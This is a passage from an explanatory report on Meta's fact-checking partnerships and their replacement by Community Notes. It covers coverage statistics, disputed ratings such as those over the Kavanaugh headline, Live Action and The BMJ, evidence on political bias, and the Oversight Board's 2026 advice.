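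The sample is too small to represent European fact-checkers, and many of those who answered had a financial interest in stronger commitments from the platforms. Still, anyone can check their complaint about the data by confirming that the published totals don't include a comparison group. Meta's figures are decent evidence that the program operated on a large scale in Europe, but they can't show how much it reduced the misinformation people saw or believed.

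### What the labels missed

CJR's *Five days of Facebook fact checking* covered a period when Donald Trump's Covid-19 diagnosis was in the news. Facebook's ten US partners debunked more than 70 claims in those five days. CJR found over 1,100 posts on Facebook and Instagram that repeated the claims, and fewer than half carried a label. Some of the unlabeled posts differed only slightly from ones that fact-checkers had rated.

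Better matching would have caught some of those posts, but it would have done little about the problem that Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) describe in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. They studied 13,206 links about vaccines that circulated on Facebook in the United States in early 2021. In experiments with more than 18,000 people, they measured how such stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used a statistical model to estimate each link's effect and combined the estimates with Facebook's data on how many people had seen each link.

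Links that fact-checkers had flagged did more damage per view than unflagged ones, but they drew only 8.7 million views, 0.3 percent of all views of vaccine links. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines drew far more views, and their estimated total effect was 46 times as large. One of the most viewed was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor who died two weeks after a Covid-19 shot. The article was accurate, but readers could easily take it as evidence that the vaccine had killed him.

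Flagged links may have had few views partly because Facebook demoted them, and the study cannot show how far they would have spread otherwise. Their low view counts therefore do not establish that fact-checkers were working on the wrong posts. The result does show a limit of the program, because the most a fact-checker can do with an accurate article is rate it Missing Context. The study covered only links, so it provides little evidence about the videos and images for which Meta created the Altered rating.

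The estimate of 46 assumes that effects measured in a survey carry over to Facebook. A later field experiment gives some reason for caution. According to *STUDY* (2026), an article in the Australian trade publication AdNews, researchers cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 percent for three months among more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users. They found no measurable change in users' political attitudes or belief in false claims, even among those who had previously seen the most misinformation. The experiment dealt with whole sources rather than single hoaxes, and three months may be too short to change long-held beliefs. Even so, an 8 percent fall in the circulation of false stories does not necessarily lead to a similar fall in the number of people who believe them.

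### Community Notes in the United States

Since April 2025, US users have seen Community Notes in place of fact-checkers' labels. In September 2026, Meta announced that the daily volume of notes was double that of the old fact-checks. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026), published in Indicator a day later, reported that 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 carried a note. On X, the figure was 20.5 percent. Mantzarlis headed the IFCN when Facebook's program began and helped set up the program, so he has a stake in its reputation. His count and Meta's can both be right, because Meta's measures the daily volume of notes and his measures the share of fact-checked posts that carry one.

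Meta counts every post with a note, whatever its subject, while Mantzarlis counted how many of the posts chosen by one fact-checking organization had one. Suppose fact-checkers used to label 100 posts a day, and notes now appear on 200, only 3 of which are posts that fact-checkers would have picked. The total has doubled, but 97 of the 100 posts that fact-checkers would have picked have no correction.

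Meta's Community Notes rules help explain why the targets differ. Contributors can add notes to politicians' posts, which Meta had exempted from fact-checking. They also choose posts they find confusing, which may be harmless. A note appears only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which is harder to achieve on divisive subjects. The posts without notes in Mantzarlis's sample included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Angie Holan, the IFCN's current director, told Indicator she worried that the claims that matter most, "especially the polarizing ones", go without notes.

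A Meta spokesperson told Indicator that the company's notes are newer than X's and need time, which could account for part of the gap. Bell reported that Meta already had 1.4 million contributors in the United States, so a shortage of them is not the obvious explanation. The comparison is limited to one organization's choices, and the posts that AFP checked on X may have been more prominent than those on Instagram. Meta's total also includes Facebook and Threads, where notes could cover more of the posts AFP checked.

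Meta's doubled volume also doesn't mean that notes have twice the effect of the old labels. A False rating demoted a post and led to penalties for the account, and a note does neither. Fact-checkers' ratings spread automatically to near-identical posts across all three of Meta's platforms, while notes can spread only within the same app and only if enough contributors agree.

Community Notes also depend partly on the professional fact-checkers they replaced. Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, analyzed notes on X and found that they cited fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had suggested. Fact-checkers' work was especially important for notes on posts that were part of a wider false narrative. If US fact-checkers publish less without Meta's money, volunteers will have fewer articles to cite. But a shortage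 of articles cannot explain the 3.0 percent on Instagram, because AFP had already published a fact check of every post in the sample.

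## What disputed ratings and complaints show, and why the US program ended

Counts of shares and labels don't show whether the fact-checkers' ratings were fair. Disputes over particular ratings left a separate record of letters, replies and, in one case, the findings of a formal review. Because the best-known disputes are unusual, they can reveal weaknesses in the rules but not how often fact-checkers made mistakes.

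### A headline about Brett Kavanaugh

In September 2018, the US Senate was considering Brett Kavanaugh for the Supreme Court. ThinkProgress, a progressive news site, published an article by Ian Millhiser with a headline that began "Brett Kavanaugh said he would kill Roe v. Wade last week." In the text, Millhiser argued only that Kavanaugh's testimony and earlier speeches strongly implied he would vote to overturn Roe v. Wade, the ruling that made abortion legal throughout the United States.

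The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine and one of the program's partners, rated the article False. Its fact-checker, Holmes Lybrand, pointed out that Kavanaugh had never said what the headline claimed, and did not address how he might vote. Under Facebook's rules, ThinkProgress could appeal the rating only to The Weekly Standard. Judd Legum, the founder of ThinkProgress, wrote that the purpose of Facebook's system was to appease the right wing, Columbia Journalism Review reported. The Intercept, a news site, republished the article as *Facebook Suppressed a Story About Brett Kavanaugh’s Opposition to Roe v. Wade* (2018).

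Nieman Lab (2018) found it troublesome that the only US partner with a declared political stance could demote a liberal outlet, but thought the magazine was right about the headline, which is all that most people on Facebook would see. The magazine does seem to have been right about that. Kavanaugh did vote to overturn Roe v. Wade in 2022, as predicted, but the headline was still inaccurate because it attributed an invented statement to him. The penalty was flawed because a False rating demoted the whole article, including an argument that Lybrand had expressly declined to judge.

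Meta exempts opinion from fact-checking unless it rests on false information. By that standard, Millhiser's forecast was opinion but the headline was not. In Poynter's *America’s always-on partisan goggles* (2018), the IFCN's Alexios Mantzarlis argued that Facebook had never settled whether its program was meant to clear up viral hoaxes, such as sharks swimming along flooded highways, or to correct every kind of inaccuracy.

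### Live Action and the IFCN's review

On August 30, 2019, Facebook told Live Action, an American anti-abortion group, that fact-checkers had rated two of its videos false. Both contained the claim that abortion is never medically necessary. One showed a speech by the group's founder, Lila Rose, and the other featured a neonatologist.

The verdict came from Health Feedback, an arm of the partner Science Feedback. In Science Feedback's *Lila Rose claim that “abortion is never medically necessary” is inaccurate*, doctors described conditions, such as heavy bleeding or infection after the waters break early, in which ending a pregnancy can save the woman's life. Rose had suggested early delivery instead, but the doctors said a fetus generally cannot survive delivery before about 24 weeks. Some of the disagreement was over the definition of abortion, which for Science Feedback, but not for Rose,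 included treatment for an ectopic pregnancy.

Four Republican senators objected mainly to who had reviewed the claim. Their letter, *Senators Hawley, Cruz, Cramer, and Braun Blast Facebook for Censoring Pro-Life Content* (2019), noted that Daniel Grossman sat on the board of an abortion-rights foundation and that Robyn Schickler was a fellow of an advocacy group. Schickler had also written in her comments that "all reasons for deciding to seek abortion care are valid," which is a moral position rather than a medical finding. The senators demanded a correction, an end to the restrictions on Live Action, and an outside audit of Facebook.

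Facebook took the fact-check off the video the same day, pending an IFCN investigation. Grossman told BuzzFeed News that he had answered a medical question, and that nobody would object to a cardiologist answering one about the heart.

The International Fact-Checking Network brought in Sarphan Uzunoglu, a journalism professor in Lebanon, who found the verdict sound. The network agreed, but ruled that Science Feedback should have told readers about the two doctors' affiliations. Science Feedback kept its verdict, added the affiliations and deleted Schickler's sentence, and it faced no penalty. A Poynter spokesman said there had been no violation of the code, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Science Feedback ‘Fell Short’ Of International Fact-Checking Network’s Standards*. His statement is hard to reconcile with the network's finding that the omission "fell short of the standards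 required of IFCN signatories."

The senators were right about disclosure, but the medical conclusion did not depend on the two doctors. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists had taken the same position in 2012. Rose rejected the outcome and told Fox News that Facebook had made itself the ultimate authority on which ideas people could share.

Uzunoglu also looked at Science Feedback's last ten fact-checks and saw no bias in how it chose claims. Ten is too few to settle the question. A fact-checker that tossed a coin each time to decide whether to check the left or the right would have about a 17 percent chance of checking the right at least seven times out of ten.

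### The BMJ and "Missing Context"

In November 2021, The BMJ, a British medical journal, published an investigation into Ventavia, a contractor that ran three of the 153 sites in Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial. The main source, Brook Jackson, had worked at Ventavia for two weeks. She alleged, among other things, that staff had mislabeled specimens and stored vaccines at the wrong temperature.

Eight days later Lead Stories, a US partner, rated the article Missing Context. In *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*, Miller (2021) explained that the headline did not indicate how few sites were involved and that the journal had not included replies from Pfizer, Ventavia or the US regulator. Many readers had taken the article as proof that the entire trial was fraudulent. A fake report that quoted the investigation and claimed police had arrested Pfizer's chief executive drew almost 50,000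 engagements on Facebook, according to Lead Stories' *Context Matters* (2022).

In *Facebook versus the BMJ*, Coombes and Davies (2022) replied that Lead Stories had not identified any errors. Lead Stories had written in its title that the journal "did NOT reveal disqualifying and ignored reports of flaws", and the article's web address contained "hoax-alert". It had also told readers that Jackson did not express "unreserved support" for Covid vaccines. Some readers reported that they could not share the investigation at all, and the administrators of one private group received a notice calling it "partly false", a rating Lead Stories had not given.

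Lead Stories refused to withdraw its article. Its editor, Alan Duke, agreed that Facebook's messages could sound "overly aggressive and scary" but said his staff could not change them. Poynter referred the journal back to Facebook, and Meta said that publishers should appeal to the fact-checker, in this case Lead Stories. In January 2022, two months after the rating, the label was still there and the journal was waiting for the IFCN to answer a formal complaint, whereas four senators had earlier got a fact-check suspended within a day.

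Lead Stories had a good reason to tell readers about the other 150 sites. But Jackson's views on vaccines gave it little reason to doubt her account of a laboratory's records, and the tweets it cited all came after the investigation. The Missing Context rating is also very broad. Every article leaves something out, so a fact-checker who applies the rating to an accurate article is partly judging how other people have misread the article.

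Lead Stories argued that an article with 123,770 likes, shares and comments clearly had not been censored. But the count had already passed 120,000 by November 18, 2021, about a week after the label was added. Nearly all the engagement therefore came in the article's first sixteen days, and the total doesn't show how widely the article would have spread afterward without the label.

### Politicians and prominent pages

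Meta never let partners rate politicians' own posts. It argued that political speech is already "the most scrutinized speech there is" and that limiting it would leave politicians less accountable, according to Snopes (2022). Poynter (2022) reported that the exemption covered Donald Trump as soon as he declared his candidacy in November 2022, although Meta did not restore his accounts until the following year.

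The exemption could also protect ordinary users who copied a politician's material. Before the British election of 2019, the Conservative Party edited an interview with Keir Starmer, then a Labour spokesman, so that he seemed unable to answer a question about Brexit. Full Fact could not rate the party's own post, so it rated copies that other people had uploaded without the party's branding. *Facebook told Full Fact to remove fact-check ratings on doctored video* (Tobitt, 2020) reported that Facebook made the charity take those ratings down. The policy was ambiguous, and Facebook did not clarify it until September 2020.

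Facebook was also lenient with some large pages. In August 2020 NBC News reported, based on leaked internal discussions, that two strikes within 90 days were supposed to make a page a "repeat offender" and reduce its reach. Employees who worked with prominent publishers and politicians could escalate a complaint about a label to senior managers, who often decided within a day. Over six months, Facebook had relaxed its rules so that Breitbart, PragerU, the commentator Charlie Kirk and other conservative pages escaped penalties. The leak does not show how Facebook treated comparable liberal pages, but it counts against the theory that the company used fact-checks to punish conservatives.

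Fact-checkers also had complaints. Reuters' *Facebook fact-checker says company must share more data to fight misinformation* (2019) reported that Full Fact had asked for data on how shares of a flagged post changed over time. Full Fact was still asking for this data in December 2020. It also wanted an independent assessment of the AI that Facebook used to match claims, and better information for publishers who might appeal.

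Partners had no say over penalties, but publishers blamed them for the results. Many partners relied on Meta for a large share of their income, which made it harder for them to push back. Gary Schwitzer, who publishes reviews of health journalism, saw a more serious problem and told The BMJ that contractors were under "inherent pressure" to find faults. Meta did pay by output, which supports his point about quantity but doesn't explain why a partner would find more faults on one political side.

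### Testing the charge of political bias

Conservatives often pointed out that fact-checkers' ratings fell more heavily on the right. Suppose the right and the left each publish 1,000 posts, of which 100 from the right and 40 from the left are false, and fact-checkers label a fifth of the false posts from each side. The right would receive 20 labels and the left 8, even though false posts from both sides were equally likely to be labeled.

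*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as accounts that had shared a pro-Biden one. They had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites.

The researchers also had ordinary people rate the sites, because critics could object that left-leaning experts decide what counts as low quality. The gap remained when they used ratings from politically balanced groups, and even from Republicans alone. They found the same pattern in other data, including some from Facebook. This is strong evidence that a neutral policy would still penalize more conservatives than liberals. It is less direct evidence about Meta's partners, because the ratings were of whole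 sites and Twitter made the suspensions.

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used Facebook's own data from the same election. It found that most of the misinformation identified by Meta's partners circulated in a part of the news with an almost entirely conservative audience, and that there was no liberal equivalent. But the study relied on the partners' ratings to decide what was misinformation, so any falsehoods on the left that fact-checkers overlooked would not have been counted. The result therefore cannot show that the fact-checkers were unbiased. The ratings by Republicans in the Twitter study are more useful here because they do not depend on fact-checkers.

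Bias could also enter when fact-checkers choose which posts to check. If each side published 100 false posts and a fact-checker examined 40 from the right and 20 from the left, she could rate them all correctly and no appeal would succeed, but the right would still get twice as many labels for the same number of falsehoods. To detect this, researchers would need a list of everything she considered, including the posts she passed over, with some measure of each post's reach and possible harm. A researcher kept a list of this kind inside AFP's French unit, but nobody has published one for the US partners.

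Uneven labeling can look like bias even when it has another cause. *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election* compared Facebook posts falsely claiming that Democrats had "found" 130,000 votes for Joe Biden in Michigan. Facebook had labeled one post but not another with the same image. Someone whose post was labeled would have reason to feel singled out, though a gap in the matching software could also explain the difference.

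The evidence so far does not establish that the US partners were biased against conservatives. Unequal totals for the two sides are not a good argument that they were, and no one has tested whether the partners chose claims evenly. Complaints from both left and right do not settle the question either, because a biased fact-checker can also annoy both sides.

### January to April 2025

Without waiting for such a test, Mark Zuckerberg announced in a five-minute video on January 7, 2025, that Meta would end the program in the United States and introduce Community Notes. He said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they have created" (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025, *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*). He also argued that complex moderation systems make mistakes, and that wrongly censoring even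 1 percent of posts would affect millions of people.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs and a former adviser to George W. Bush, told Fox viewers that the program had been "well-intentioned at the outset". In the company's written announcement, *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, he argued more specifically that experts' own biases had affected what some of them chose to check and how. Outsiders have the least data to examine that kind of bias. Meta ran the queue and could have released the data, but it published none with the announcement.

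Zuckerberg's point about censorship applies better to Meta's systems for removing posts than to fact-checking, since partners could not remove anything. A False rating did cut a post's reach, which was what publishers minded most and what Neil Brown of Poynter left out when he said that "fact-checkers never censored anything". But Meta had designed that penalty and could have dropped it while keeping the labels. Meta's own earlier survey is evidence against Zuckerberg's point about trust. According to a description that Meta dated June 2021, 63 percent of surveyed people who had seen its warnings thought Meta applied them fairly.

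Angie Holan replied for the IFCN that fact-checkers had added information rather than taken posts down, and she attributed the decision to political pressure. Trump had threatened the year before to send Zuckerberg to prison. When a reporter asked whether the change was a response to those threats, Trump answered, "Probably, yeah." Trump could not know Zuckerberg's motives and had an interest in appearing influential, but Zuckerberg himself called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point", so politics was at least part of his stated reasoning. The US program closed on April 7, 2025.

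### The program outside the United States

When Meta renewed contracts abroad, it often paid less. Fact-checkers also faced lawsuits and harassment. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 20.4 percent of organizations reported lawsuits in 2025, up from 16.4 percent a year earlier, while the share reporting harassment fell from 78 to 65 percent.

Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out if it expanded Community Notes outside the United States. The Board responded on March 26, 2026, in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. It advised Meta to leave out countries in crisis or prolonged conflict and, initially, those with a history of large disinformation networks. It also said Meta should prove it can protect note writers' anonymity before introducing the program in repressive states. The Board warned that an algorithm built around a single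 political divide may not account for divisions of language, religion or caste. A note could then win approval from several majority groups and still mislead people about a minority.

Meta had not asked the Board to compare the two systems, and the Board made no independent recommendation on keeping or ending fact-checking, although it had serious doubts that notes alone could deal with harmful misinformation. Geo News overstated the opinion when it reported that the Board had asked Meta not to replace fact-checking. Many of the 23 public comments favored combining the two systems. The EFCSN, for example, proposed a "fast lane" in which certified fact-checkers would have their notes approved automatically or their votes given more weight.

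In June 2026, Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO* that it would implement the Board's advice "in part". The Board had asked to see Meta's criteria for each country every six months. Meta promised updates but did not specify their form. In August, a group of US House members asked Meta how notes compared with the amount of misinformation that fact-checkers used to flag, according to Rep. Kevin Mullin's office.

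The Latin American test of Community Notes that Bell described began in September 2026 and covers 16 countries. The Board had earlier asked Meta whether its list of countries with fact-checking partners would stay accurate once Community Notes expanded, and Meta replied that the list was "subject to change periodically."
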